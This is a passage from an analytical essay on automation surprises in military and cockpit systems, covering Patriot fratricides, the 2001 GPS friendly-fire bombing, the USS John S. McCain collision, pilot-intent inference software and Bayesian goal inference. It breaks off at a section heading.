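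Some people near the batteries knew that the screens could be wrong. In an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Riggs, a reporter embedded with Patriot units, describes false ballistic missile tracks, some of which corresponded to friendly aircraft and others to nothing. He recalls a representative of Raytheon, the main contractor, bursting into a command post shouting, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise". In 1992, Hawley had written an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated air defence, and a technical specialist from the Army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything.

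Although Hawley had given that warning, he does not claim to have predicted the particular accident. He writes that human-factors researchers are good at predicting the kinds of error a system will produce, but very weak at predicting when or how often those errors will occur. The board agreed with him more than the argument over the reprimand suggests. It criticized training that emphasized "rote drills" over judgment and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a low standard.

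After White's death, the Air Force took firing authority away from the batteries and required its own specific authorization for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. Hawley says this in effect took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. US Patriot units had made 11 engagements by then. Nine were against ballistic missiles, all successful by the Army's count, and two were against friendly aircraft. Requiring permission can therefore prevent some successful intercepts as well as mistaken shots at friendly aircraft.

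The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications, but progress was slow. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, describe a unit that spent 2005 and 2006 preparing to test software meant to fix problems Patriot had in the war. The unit completed its training events but did not meet its performance objectives. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

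### How the Navy governed a similar weapon

The US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can work in much the same way. Kahn and colleagues compare its functions with Patriot's and find close equivalents, including a setting in which either system fires at threats that meet its criteria unless a person intervenes.

The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained operators to respond quickly, while the Navy preferred human decisions. Several qualified sailors help to identify a track even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be malfunctioning and told sailors to send aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A Navy crew following that instruction might well have shot down the Tornado too.

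The Navy's approach had already failed in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 during a fight with Iranian vessels and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, misread the information and reported a descending military one. In the Patriot case, by contrast, the system's classification was wrong and the operators accepted it.

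The comparison shows that the same capability can carry different risks depending on the rules around it, but it cannot show which policy is safer. It rests on a few accidents over many years, and Kahn and colleagues do not say how many tracks each service handled or how many real attacks it stopped. Hawley and Mares report that, in the Navy's case, more than ten years of research after the Vincennes led to recommendations to train whole teams as well as individuals and to practise decisions outside routine drills. Both recommendations apply to the standby arrangement, which involved several crews and was not a standard drill.

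### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. Its January 2023 revision requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testing, training and procedures must also provide confidence that a weapon will complete engagements within a timeframe, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing.

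The requirement to follow intentions would only partly cover the order of 2 April, because it is mainly about keeping an engagement within intended limits, and the tactical director had not intended to start one. The directive's interface requirements are closer to his problem. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, give them transparent feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A battery that fires when ordered to get ready would have trouble meeting the last requirement.

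Hawley's experience is a reason for caution about what such language achieves. Air defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under an earlier requirement for "positive human control", which he says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met if someone was at the control station, even if that person didn't know enough to intervene. The 2023 wording is more specific, and testers can check whether a system meets it. They could put the launchers on standby, introduce a false track, order the battery to ready and see whether the operators predict the launch. But they would have to test the procedures units adopt in the field as well as those in the manual.

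## A GPS receiver and a ship's helm that changed state unnoticed

Readying the Patriot launchers was a deliberate change, but equipment can also change state as a side effect of routine maintenance, and its operator may keep using it as if nothing had changed.

On 5 December 2001, a US Air Force combat controller, whose job is to direct aircraft from the ground, was arranging an air strike on a Taliban outpost north of Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. The battery in his GPS receiver died, and he replaced it. According to the Washington Post report *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002), the receiver showed its own position when it came back on, and the controller passed that position to a B-52 bomber as the target.

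The 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb hit a command post that US soldiers shared with Afghan allies, among them Hamid Karzai, who soon became the country's interim leader. It killed three US Special Forces soldiers and five Afghans. Loeb reports that it injured 20 Americans and 18 Afghans. *Third U.S. Service Member Succumbs to 'Friendly Fire' Wounds* (Rhem, 2001), a Pentagon news story from the day of the strike, put the number of injured Americans at 19.

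### The same target in two formats

A few minutes earlier, the controller had used the receiver to calculate the outpost's position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a strike by a Navy F/A-18. The B-52's crew needed decimal degrees, so he did a second calculation. The battery died just after he finished.

He apparently assumed that a new battery would leave the target on the screen. The receiver's rule was to start up with its own location, which suits a soldier who is lost and wants to know where he is. The only cue Loeb mentions is the coordinates themselves, and the controller would have had trouble seeing that they were wrong. Suppose the outpost's latitude was 31° 30′ 36″. In decimal degrees, that is

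31 + 30/60 + 36/3600 = 31.510

A kilometre of latitude is about 0.009 degrees, so a command post one kilometre north of the outpost would be at 31.519, which differs from the outpost's latitude only in the last digit. The controller also could not easily check the new number against the one for the F/A-18, which was in the other format.

### One unnamed official

This explanation comes from one senior defence official, whom the Post did not name. Keeter reported that Central Command and the Air Force had assembled a team to review the bombing, but in March 2002 a Central Command spokesman told the Post that the investigation had not cleared review. No released version seems to be available. Later retellings add little, since Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002) cited the Post, and Time told the battery story as fact in 2014 without naming a source.

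The explanation roughly fits where the bomb fell, which the Pentagon first gave as about 100 metres from the troops. But Loeb writes that the controller had already recorded the converted position when the battery died, and does not explain why the controller then relied on the screen. Udell (2002), in *The GPS friendly fire incident*, quotes a reader who remembered a newspaper account in which the controller had not yet converted the coordinates. In that case he would have needed the receiver again. This is weak evidence, because the reader could not find the article.

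### A safer restart

The official thought the controller had made "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and that the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem, because soldiers needed to know that the receiver defaulted to its own location after a battery change. Training would have helped, but the controller would have had to remember this while a bomber was approaching and his equipment had just failed. Udell's discussion began with the software designer Alan Cooper, who had used the accident as an example of a design flaw.

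The receiver could be redesigned to restart with whatever was on the screen before. That would have prevented this accident, but it could cause the opposite one, in which a soldier asks for help and reads out an old target as his own position. A safer default would be to show no coordinates until the user chooses "my position" or "last target", which adds one button press. A large "YOUR POSITION" label would avoid the extra press, but a hurried user might read only the digits.

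The bomber's crew, or a program on board, could also have checked the target against the controller's own position, if they had been given it. An alarm could at least have stopped a strike on that exact position, which no controller wants. A broader alarm, for any target near friendly troops, would have gone off often because, as Rhem reports, the troops were deliberately calling in strikes close to themselves.

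### The mode the captain trusted

The receiver would have seemed to work normally until the bomb fell. The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain, by contrast, noticed a problem within about twenty seconds and had three minutes to work out what it was. On 21 August 2017, the ship turned into the path of the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait, and the collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48.

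In a ProPublica investigation, Miller, Rose and colleagues describe the ship's Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, which the defence contractor Northrop Grumman developed and the McCain received in 2016. The system put the rudder and propeller controls on touch screens. Two stations, the helm and the lee helm, sat side by side on the bridge. Sailors could assign steering or speed control to either one, and could also steer from aft steering, a backup station near the stern.

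The rule for transferring steering between stations depended on the mode. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, sailors at both stations had to press buttons to transfer control. In backup manual mode, the software automatically made control available to the other stations, and a sailor at any of them could take it without the helmsman's agreement. This was sensible because sailors elsewhere had to be able to steer without waiting for approval if an attack destroyed the bridge.

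The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, preferred backup manual mode because he had stopped trusting the automation. The system had issued 63 alerts that August. Most concerned steering, and most were false or quickly fixed. After another false alarm at about 4:35 that morning, he ordered the switch to backup manual. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it," he told investigators. According to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Releases Its Analysis of the USS John S McCain Collision*, crews on similarly equipped ships commonly used backup manual, although written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal one.

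Sanchez expected the simpler mode to give him more direct control, and it did, but it also removed the two-person check. He had not clearly understood that it would, and apparently neither had the Navy. As with the Patriot launchers on standby, a precaution against one fault in the automation had created another hazard.

### From 5:19 to 5:24

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, released in 2017, gives some times to the second. At about 5:19, Sanchez, the captain, saw that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold the course while also adjusting the speed. Bordeaux had steered the ship only six times before. Sanchez ordered him to keep the steering and told the watch team to move speed control to the lee helm, where Dontrius Mitchell would take it. Nobody had discussed the transfer at the previous day's briefing, and Bordeaux could remember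 doing one only once or twice.

At 5:20:39, steering control shifted to the lee helm, which nobody had ordered. Bordeaux had been holding between one and four degrees of right rudder to stay on course against the current, so when the rudder moved to the centre, the ship began to turn left. Eight seconds after the steering shifted, the lee helm also received control of the port propeller shaft, which was part of what the captain wanted.

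Bordeaux turned his wheel, got no response and reported that he had lost steering. The tanker was about 580 yards away. At 5:21, the crew announced a steering failure and sent sailors to aft steering. They also switched to the spare steering units, which could not help because the ones in use were working properly.

The lee helm took control of the starboard shaft at about 5:22:04, and a second later the captain ordered the ship to slow to 10 knots. Mitchell lowered the speed of the port shaft. The starboard shaft kept turning at full speed, and the uneven thrust pushed the ship further left. The log gives the following values:

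| Time | Course (degrees) | Speed (knots) | Station with steering | Shaft speed ordered, port / starboard (rpm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:21:00 | 228.7 | 18.6 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 |
| 5:22:00 | 216.3 | 18.4 | Lee helm | 87 / 87 |
| 5:22:40 | 204.4 | 16.6 | Lee helm | 44 / 87 |
| 5:23:06 | 192 | 15.6 | Aft steering | 32 / 87 |
| 5:23:24 | 182.8 | 13.8 | Helm | Matched |
| 5:23:44 | 177 | 11.8 | Aft steering | Matched |

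The ship had been on a course of 230 degrees before the steering moved. It turned about 14 degrees in the 81 seconds up to 5:22, and then about 22 degrees in the next minute, most of it with the shafts mismatched. The rate of turn had not been rising before the order to slow down, so the shaft mismatch probably caused most of the extra turn.

At 5:22:45, the executive officer noticed that the ship was not slowing as quickly as expected, a good clue that one shaft was still driving it forward. In response, the captain ordered 5 knots, and Mitchell reduced the port shaft again, which made the mismatch worse. Mitchell finally matched the throttles at 5:23:24. The tanker struck the ship 34 seconds later.

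The slowdown may also have misled the tanker's master. The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), Singapore's official investigation, reports that he expected a naval vessel to be fast enough to pass safely ahead of him. By then the destroyer was slowing on its captain's orders.

### Evidence for the wrong fault

The loss of steering was an automation surprise in the strict sense, since the system was working as designed. Bordeaux assumed he would keep the steering unless someone told him otherwise, but in backup manual mode another station could take it. His screen and Mitchell's both showed which station had control, but in a small box of green text slightly larger than 12-point type. To see the problem, either man would have had to doubt an assumption he had no reason to question and then look for the box in the dark, with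 ships close by.

A steering failure was the more obvious explanation. The wheel had no effect, the ship was leaving its course, and the system had been reporting steering faults for months. Sanchez looked at an indicator that correctly showed the rudder at zero, which made the left turn even harder to understand. The Navy report criticizes the senior officers for not questioning Bordeaux's claim. They should have asked who had the steering, although a crew that has seen 63 alerts in a month is likely to believe another one.

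Another unspoken assumption was about the throttles. While Bordeaux had both shafts, their controls were "ganged", so moving one moved the other. The software transferred the shafts one at a time, and the controls were unganged during the transfer. Anthony Gillilan, who supervised both sailors, transferred the port shaft, but the steering emergency interrupted him before he could transfer the starboard one. Mitchell remembered ticking a box on the screen to gang the controls again. According to the Navy's data, they stayed separate, and nobody on the bridge noticed.

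Investigators never established who moved steering control. Bordeaux, Mitchell and a third sailor denied touching any control that could have done it. The confidential Navy report that Miller and colleagues reviewed concludes that a sailor must have moved it, because the system's digital logs showed no malfunction. That inference is sound only if the logs recorded every relevant fault. The public Navy report is unclear about what the captain ordered. Its narrative says he wanted only speed control moved to the lee helm, but one of its findings says a supervisor should have ordered *steering* moved there to carry out his order.

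### The red button

The crew could have regained control of the steering without understanding what had gone wrong. A large red button at the helm would have taken steering from every other station and returned it to Bordeaux. A second button at aft steering would have done the same for the sailors there. But many of the crew believed that pressing the button on the bridge sent control to aft steering.

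Aft steering took control at 5:23:01. A sailor on the bridge tried to help by pressing the red button there, and at 5:23:16 steering returned to the helm. For 11 seconds, Bordeaux's station had the working steering that the crew had been trying to recover. Then aft steering took control again, as everyone had intended.

During these exchanges, the rudder also swung 33 degrees to the left. The Navy blames the aft helmsman for taking control without first checking the rudder order set on his console. The Singapore investigators describe the movement as a steering test. Either way, it turned the ship further towards the tanker and left the crew with less time.

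### Default, display or training

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report in 2019. Several of the board's 27 findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker lists, bear on whether one remedy would have been enough. The board found that if the crew had pressed the override button at the helm when steering seemed lost, they would have regained control and would likely have avoided the collision. Correct training on that button could therefore probably have prevented the collision.

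The board also found that backup manual mode allowed the accidental transfer, and that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". To address the problem earlier, the software could have required two people by default for any transfer between neighbouring stations on the bridge. Aft steering could still have taken over alone in an emergency, which would have kept the protection against battle damage. The two-person check might also have failed, because both sailors were expecting to approve a transfer and could have approved the wrong one without reading it. It also would not have addressed the problem with the throttles.

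A better display could have made the state of both the steering and the throttles clear. The screen might have flashed "STEERING IS AT LEE HELM" whenever Bordeaux turned a wheel that had no effect. He would then have seen the message just as he began to suspect a failure, without having to search for it. Two physical throttle levers side by side make a mismatch easy to see and feel. Woods and Sarter had noted that displays usually contain the evidence of a mismatch, so the green text met only a low standard by containing it.

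The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gave the probable cause as the Navy's lack of effective oversight, rather than any of these. That lack of oversight led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The report listed the use of backup manual mode, the crew's loss of situation awareness, and their failure to follow the emergency procedures for lost steering as contributing factors. The Navy's own summary of causes named the crew's mistakes and lack of proficiency and did not mention the design.

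The NTSB's explanation is better than the Navy's because it shows why so many people lacked the same knowledge. The chief petty officer who trained the crew on the system had received at most an hour of instruction. The ship's manual was three years out of date, and the bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. Gillilan and Mitchell had come from a cruiser with different controls. According to Soule's summary of the NTSB's analysis, the qualification standards did not require sailors to demonstrate a transfer between stations. The board also found that the watch team, and Mitchell in particular, were acutely fatigued, which would have made even good training less reliable.

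But the board's wording treats the design as secondary, and training is a weak safeguard against an error that the software makes easy. Every new helmsman has to learn about the green box for as long as the ship sails. A redesign has to be done only once, although the Navy then has to install it on dozens of ships.

### What the Navy changed

The Navy first changed its instructions, warning every destroyer about accidental transfers and telling captains to divide steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the system. Sanchez had ordered this arrangement at 5:19, but his mistake was to do so in heavy traffic, which the NTSB found had increased the risk of an accident. If Bordeaux and Mitchell had started their watch with the duties already divided, nobody would have needed to transfer control near the tanker.

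The Navy also prosecuted two people. It charged Sanchez with homicide but dropped that charge before he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence. Miller and colleagues argue that the Navy prosecuted them while its own investigators were learning how much the design had contributed. A Navy spokesman replied that the accident had no single cause and cited complacency and disregard for watch duties.

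Hardware changes took longer. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy planned to put physical throttles and simpler touch screens on new destroyers and to refit 32 existing ones over seven years, with Northrop Grumman doing the work. Meanwhile, captains have had to certify since late 2018 that their crews know how to transfer control between stations. For that certification to cover what happened to Bordeaux, an examiner would also have to transfer steering to another station without telling the helmsman and time how long he takes to find it.

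## Cockpit systems that infer what the crew is doing

Since the 1980s, engineers have tried to write software that infers what the operator is doing and adjusts itself to suit. This is the reverse of the McCain case, in which the helmsman had to work out what state his machine was in. Correct inferences leave the operator with less to enter and less to look for, but wrong ones make the system support a goal the operator doesn't have, as when the camera drone treated a glance at the map as interest in a village.

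### From a switch to a goal

One of the first large attempts was the Pilot's Associate, a US research program for fighter aircraft. *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) describes it as a network of cooperating expert systems that helped the pilot manage information and control the aircraft. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the program and managed it jointly with an Air Force laboratory.

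*Assessing the Impact of Modeling Limits on Intelligent Systems*, a NASA report by Rouse and Hammer, explains how one cockpit system chose what to display. One module showed significant events, such as a compressor stall. Another showed the information the pilot needed for any active plans. A plan became active if the pilot accepted a proposal from the planning software, or if the software inferred the plan from what the pilot did.

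The inference used rules that linked actions to plans and plans to goals. We can picture them as a graph with goals at the top, plans for reaching each goal in the middle, and the actions that make up each plan at the bottom. Suppose the goal "survive a missile attack" has two plans under it, "outmanoeuvre the missile" and "decoy the missile". If the pilot releases a flare, the software follows the link up to the decoy plan and then to the survival goal. It then displays the information the decoy plan requires, such as the missile's bearing and the number of flares left.

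A hard turn is more ambiguous because it could be part of "outmanoeuvre the missile" or "turn towards the next waypoint". To tell which, the software needs context, such as whether a missile warning is on. Schneider (2020), in *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, an Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation, describes the graphs in such systems as Bayesian, meaning that they assign a probability to each possible explanation.

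The rules came from people, but some were lost during development. According to Rouse and Hammer, experts first filled in paper forms within a structure the engineers had already designed. The engineers then changed and reorganized the rules considerably to make the software perform adequately, and rarely asked the experts whether the changes were suitable. The finished software could show the pilot an unhelpful screen, either because it activated a plan the pilot was not following or because it attached the wrong information to the right plan.

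A pilot can also do something that no plan in the graph explains, such as rocking the stick from side to side because it feels stiff. If the movement matches no plan, the software activates nothing new and the screens stay as they are, which is fairly harmless. But if the movement happens to resemble an evasive manoeuvre, the software may clear the screen for a missile that does not exist. This is another case of misspecification, in which an incorrect plan can look like a good explanation when the graph does not contain the right one.

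Rouse and Hammer give a similar example about landing gear. If software has no representation of the circuit behind the gear light, it will "confidently" conclude that the gear is not locked, although a sensor in the circuit may have failed. They doubt that ordinary flight tests would find such gaps, because people design tests around conditions they already know about.

### A helicopter cockpit that rearranges itself

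The US Army followed with the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a five-year, $80 million program for a future attack and scout helicopter with a crew of two. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (1999), by Miller and Boeing's Matthew Hannen, describes the program's display software, the Cockpit Information Manager. Army helicopters suit intent inference better than most settings because pilots train extensively in set procedures, so engineers can list most of the tasks a crew might be performing.

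The software used a network of tasks prepared for the mission before takeoff. Each task had conditions for starting and finishing, which the crew's actions or outside events could meet. For example, if the sensors detected an unexpected threat, the software activated a task called Actions on Contact.

But sensors miss some threats, such as rifle fire, so the software also compared the crew's behaviour with stored templates. If the pilot started evading, swung the weapons round and made certain radio calls, the software could infer contact with an enemy that no sensor had registered. This is probably the best case for intent inference, because the crew knew something important that the machine could not detect and were too busy to enter it.

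Miller illustrates the displays with a scenario lasting about two minutes:

| Active task | Typical change to the displays |
|---|---|
| Ingress (flying towards the objective) | The map covers a wide area and shows routes and other navigation symbols |
| Actions on Contact | The map zooms in on the threat, and threat symbols replace navigation symbols |
| Attack | A weapons page may replace the copilot's flight page, and a window explains the recommended firing position |
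| Egress (flying away) | The map widens again and the navigation symbols return |

The manager worked out a new layout whenever the active tasks changed. It listed the information each task required, chose symbols and screens to show it, and estimated the crew's workload. Then it scored the layout and, if time allowed, looked for a better one.

Unlike the imaginary drone planner's formula, the score included penalties for going against what pilots expected, such as moving a window from its usual place. Funk and Miller's *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* describes such changes as "poor form", but says the manager would still make them if the gain was large enough. The penalties could cover only expectations that someone had recorded before the flight.

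### Eight pilots in a simulator

In February and March 1998, eight pilots in four crews tried the system in Boeing's full-mission simulator. Each pilot had about 14 hours of classroom training and 11 hours in the simulator over two weeks. Each crew flew 14 test scenarios of 20 to 50 minutes and four realistic missions of an hour or more in which they chose their own tactics. The crews had the same advanced sensors, communications and targeting equipment on every flight, but had the associate on only half of them.

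The software that inferred intent ran for only one task, Actions on Contact. Miller reports that pilots rated its accuracy on a five-point scale from "never" to "always". Their average rating was 4.15, a little above "frequently", for how often the task became active when it should have, and 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then", for how often it became active when they meant to continue past the threat.

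These ratings don't give an error rate, because "now and then" may mean every other mission to one pilot and one in ten to another. They do suggest that the software was better at detecting real contacts than at avoiding false alarms. The developers' list of improvements also included a better way to tell Actions on Contact from a deliberate attack. Crews do many of the same things in both, such as manoeuvring and pointing weapons, but in a deliberate attack they have come looking for the enemy.

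The pilots said they overrode or corrected the displays between "seldom" and "now and then", and corrected the choice of symbols less often. These answers do not measure how often the software misidentified the pilot's task, because a pilot may correct a display after disliking where a window appears, even when the software has identified the task correctly.

The pilots' average workload score on a standard NASA questionnaire was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a statistically significant difference. All eight could turn off any of the display behaviours, but they left everything on for the full missions. Their ratings of their own performance did not differ significantly between missions with and without the associate, and Miller and Hannen had not yet finished analysing how well the crews had actually performed.

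The pilots in the evaluation liked the associate and found it less tiring to work with. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about intent inference, because the associate also had software that combined sensor data and planned routes, and most of its tasks became active without any guess about what the crew wanted. A direct test would have compared the same associate with the inference switched on and off.

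### Four buttons

In most such systems, the crew can see the software's guess only through its effects on the displays. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate also had a small panel of four text buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main instruments. One button showed the software's estimate of the mission phase, and the other three showed its estimates of the most important task for the pilot, the copilot and the associate itself. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and enter a different task.

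Suppose the copilot's weapons page disappears in the middle of an attack. Without a panel showing which task the software has inferred, he can't tell why. The software may have recorded the attack as finished, or it may have the right task but the wrong display settings for it. He can bring the page back by hand, but if the inferred task is wrong, the next change will be wrong too. If the panel reads "Egress", he can see the error and correct the task once.

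The panel also gives the crew a continuous backbrief without being asked. Funk and Miller argue that operators need something like this even if the inference is always right. They imagine a driver who realizes in conversation that she needs milk, just before her navigation system tells her to turn right. Even if the system has correctly inferred her new destination, she can't tell whether the turn leads to the shop or follows the old route unless the system shows the change. She has to check, which takes some of the effort the system was meant to save.

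Human crews settle such questions by talking. By one informal estimate early in the design work, an Apache helicopter's two crew members spent nearly a third of their time telling each other what they were doing, what they intended and what they wanted from the other. The Pilot's Associate was designed for single-seat fighters, where the pilot had no crewmate to talk to. Funk and Miller, who had worked with both programs, concede that they made the Pilot's Associate too autonomous to some extent.

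They describe a three-way trade-off. A system can adapt more to the situation if the operator manages more, which adds to the workload, or if the software manages more, which makes the system less predictable. The panel took a little of the pilot's attention but let him see why the displays had changed. The pilots rated the four buttons between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5, where 4 meant "of considerable use", although some complained that they had too little training with them. Funk and Miller suggest that the panel may have helped pilots tolerate the mistakes. That is plausible, but the experiment could not show it, because no crew flew the associate without the panel.

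The panel was also limited to the tasks that engineers had included in the task network. A crew might break off an attack to pick up a wingman who had crashed. If the network had no rescue task, the crew could see that the software was wrong but could not enter what they were doing.

### How the operator wants it done

Even when the panel correctly shows "Attack," it doesn't show how the pilot wants to attack. Schneider argues that research on intent has focused on what operators mean to do and paid remarkably little attention to how they want to do it. Associates are built on the assumption that the operator wants to reach a goal by the methods their builders put in the graph. Schneider also complains that associates' reasoning is hard to see and that operators have trouble correcting a wrong estimate. The second complaint is a little overstated for the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, whose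 panel allowed that kind of correction, but the panel had no button for specifying how to do a task.

Schneider's alternative, Operationalized Intent, consists mainly of a hierarchy of quality goals and a list of constraints. The goals, ranked by priority, describe how well or in what way the team should do the work, and the constraints limit how the team may do it.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flies as wingman to a pilot who is keeping radio silence while passing a radar site. Both have the route, but the wingman can fly low to stay hidden, climb to see further, or stay close to the pilot to protect him. If its software can estimate that the pilot's current priority is staying hidden, the wingman can fly low without being told. A border that neither aircraft may cross is a constraint, because a better view would never justify crossing it.

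Schneider was thinking of operators who already supervise several automated functions. The crew of an MQ-9 Reaper drone works with several, including an autopilot, a route planner, sensor tracking and health monitoring. An associate tells other software only which actions to take. A shared estimate of priorities could instead let each program adjust its own behaviour, so that the route planner avoids the radar while the sensor software accepts a poorer picture.

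He tested the idea in a simulation of remotely piloted aircraft. Participants ranked nine quality goals at several points, while disturbances during each trial changed the situation. The disturbances were necessary because software could have appeared accurate by repeating the same ranking if nobody's priorities had changed. Operators also had to have similar enough priorities in similar situations for the software to apply what it learned from one to another.

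An existing label-ranking algorithm, which predicts an order rather than a single category, then estimated the rankings from the data. Nine goals can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so few estimates would match the operator's own ranking exactly, and Schneider measured how far each one diverged from it. He judged the accuracy acceptable by heuristic thresholds, which are closer to rules of thumb than to a standard of safe performance. He concluded only that giving software a real-time model of the operator's intent is "potentially feasible".

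A threshold of this kind doesn't distinguish the mistakes that matter from those that don't. Nine goals form 36 pairs, and if the software swaps either the operator's top two goals or the bottom two, 35 pairs are still in the right order. Swapping the top two could send the wingman up into the radar's view, while swapping the bottom two might change nothing. A designer would need to test how the aircraft behaves when the ranking is slightly wrong, as well as measure how wrong the ranking is.

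The participants' own rankings are also an imperfect standard, for the same reason as the verdicts of Shattuck's battalion commanders. People may rank goals differently when they stop to think than when they are flying. If they can reliably rank their goals in mid-mission and have time to enter the ranking, the designer could simply let them do so.

### Learning a decision without its reason

Cognitive Shadow, a Canadian decision aid, infers less than the associates do. It learns which decisions an expert tends to make in different circumstances and uses that pattern to advise an operator, without needing a list of plans or goals. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) propose using it for maritime surveillance, where melting Arctic ice is bringing more traffic.

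The method relies on an old observation that experts apply their own rules inconsistently. A tired officer may wave through a ship that she would have queried in the morning. A model fitted to hundreds of her decisions averages out such lapses and can then show her what she usually does. It can do so proactively, by recommending a decision, or correctively, by responding to one she has made.

The operator may have a good reason to depart from her usual pattern. Suppose a ship has its identification signal switched off and shows several other suspicious features, but the coastguard has just told her by radio that it is a known trawler with an electrical fault, so she marks it friendly. Cognitive Shadow has data on the features but not on the call, so its model recommends "suspect". The software cannot distinguish her decision from a lapse. The disagreement gives her a reason to look again,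 but it doesn't show whether she or the model is right.

Her answer may also affect later advice, because Cognitive Shadow adjusts its models to user feedback. If it adjusts to her answer about the trawler, it may rate the next ship with the same features as less suspicious, and that ship might be a smuggler. Without the adjustment, it will keep flagging her decisions whenever she has information it lacks. An "I have other information" button would let her decline the advice without training the software to treat such ships as harmless, though in a hurry she might press it out of habit.

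Schulze and colleagues describe a newer function that may help with part of this. A second model finds patterns in the first model's errors and estimates how reliable the first model's advice is in the present situation. It could learn, for instance, that the advice is often wrong about ships with an intermediate number of suspicious features, and warn the officer. But it bases the estimate on recorded attributes of the situation, which are the same for the trawler and the smuggler, so both would get the same estimate. Someone also has to find out which past decisions were wrong, and at sea this may take months or never be possible.

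Schulze and colleagues report an experiment done to prepare for a test of the tool. The 35 participants, almost nine in ten of them students, worked without it in a simulation. In each 12-minute scenario, they classified 30 vessels by counting suspicious features. A vessel with up to two was friendly, one with three or four was uncertain, and one with five or more was suspect. The features changed twice during a scenario, so participants had to keep checking.

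After the researchers excluded four low outliers, the remaining participants classified about 81 per cent of the vessels correctly. They recognized at least 95 per cent of the friendly vessels in every scenario, but in the hardest one they identified only 60 per cent of the suspect vessels and called most of the rest uncertain. Schulze and colleagues interpret this as a cautious strategy that avoids false alarms. It could equally be dangerous, depending on the consequences of missing a suspect vessel.

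One purpose of the session was to collect training data for Cognitive Shadow, and a shared bias like this is harder to remove than random lapses. If ten people see a vessel with exactly five suspicious features and six of them call it uncertain, a model that copies the most common answer will learn "uncertain" and then correct the four who counted properly. The researchers can catch this error in the laboratory because they wrote the rule and know the right answer for every vessel. But a learned model is most useful where nobody can write such a rule, and there a bias shared by all the experts would be indistinguishable from expertise.

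## Why actions and orders do not reveal a goal by themselves

Cockpit software can misidentify a pilot's task if engineers left that task off the software's list of options. Any program that infers a goal from behaviour runs the same risk, and it may assign a very high probability to the wrong goal. Most of these programs use a calculation short enough to do by hand.

### From a choice to a probability

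Suppose a planner, meaning a piece of planning software, records which roads an operator picks for supply convoys and estimates what he wants. It needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they tend to take the action that serves their goal best, but sometimes take another, and do so less often the worse that other action is. The planner can then work backwards from the action to the goal. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023), which applies the method to animated characters, does this in two steps that combine into one formula:

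P(goal | action) ∝ P(goal) × exp(β × V(action, goal)) / Σ exp(β × V(option, goal))

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the planner assigned to the goal before it recorded the action. V is how much an action is worth to someone with that goal. The sum runs over all the options the operator had, so that their probabilities add up to 1. The planner calculates the right-hand side for every goal on its list, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

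β is the operator's assumed reliability. At zero, he picks at random whatever his goal is, and his choices are no evidence of anything. As β grows, he takes the best option more and more consistently. If the preferred road is worth 2 more than the other and β is 1, he takes it with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. At a β of 3, the figure is 0.998.

The formula covers only a narrow range of human error. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which uses it to infer goals from written descriptions, notes that it accounts for non-systematic deviations from the best action. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) separates mistaken goals, mistaken plans and mistakes in carrying out a plan, and argues that the formula covers only low-level mistakes in action. It fits an operator whose finger slips on the screen, but not one who makes the same mistake every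 day because his map is outdated.

The planner also needs an accurate list of the operator's options. Suppose the bridge on the short road is down, but the planner's map still shows it standing. The operator takes the long road because it is the only one open. With only one option, the fraction in the formula equals 1 under every goal, so the choice gives no evidence about his goal. But the planner counts two options, so it may treat the choice as strong evidence that he prefers long roads. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that they found some of these errors to be catastrophic.

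### Short, short, long

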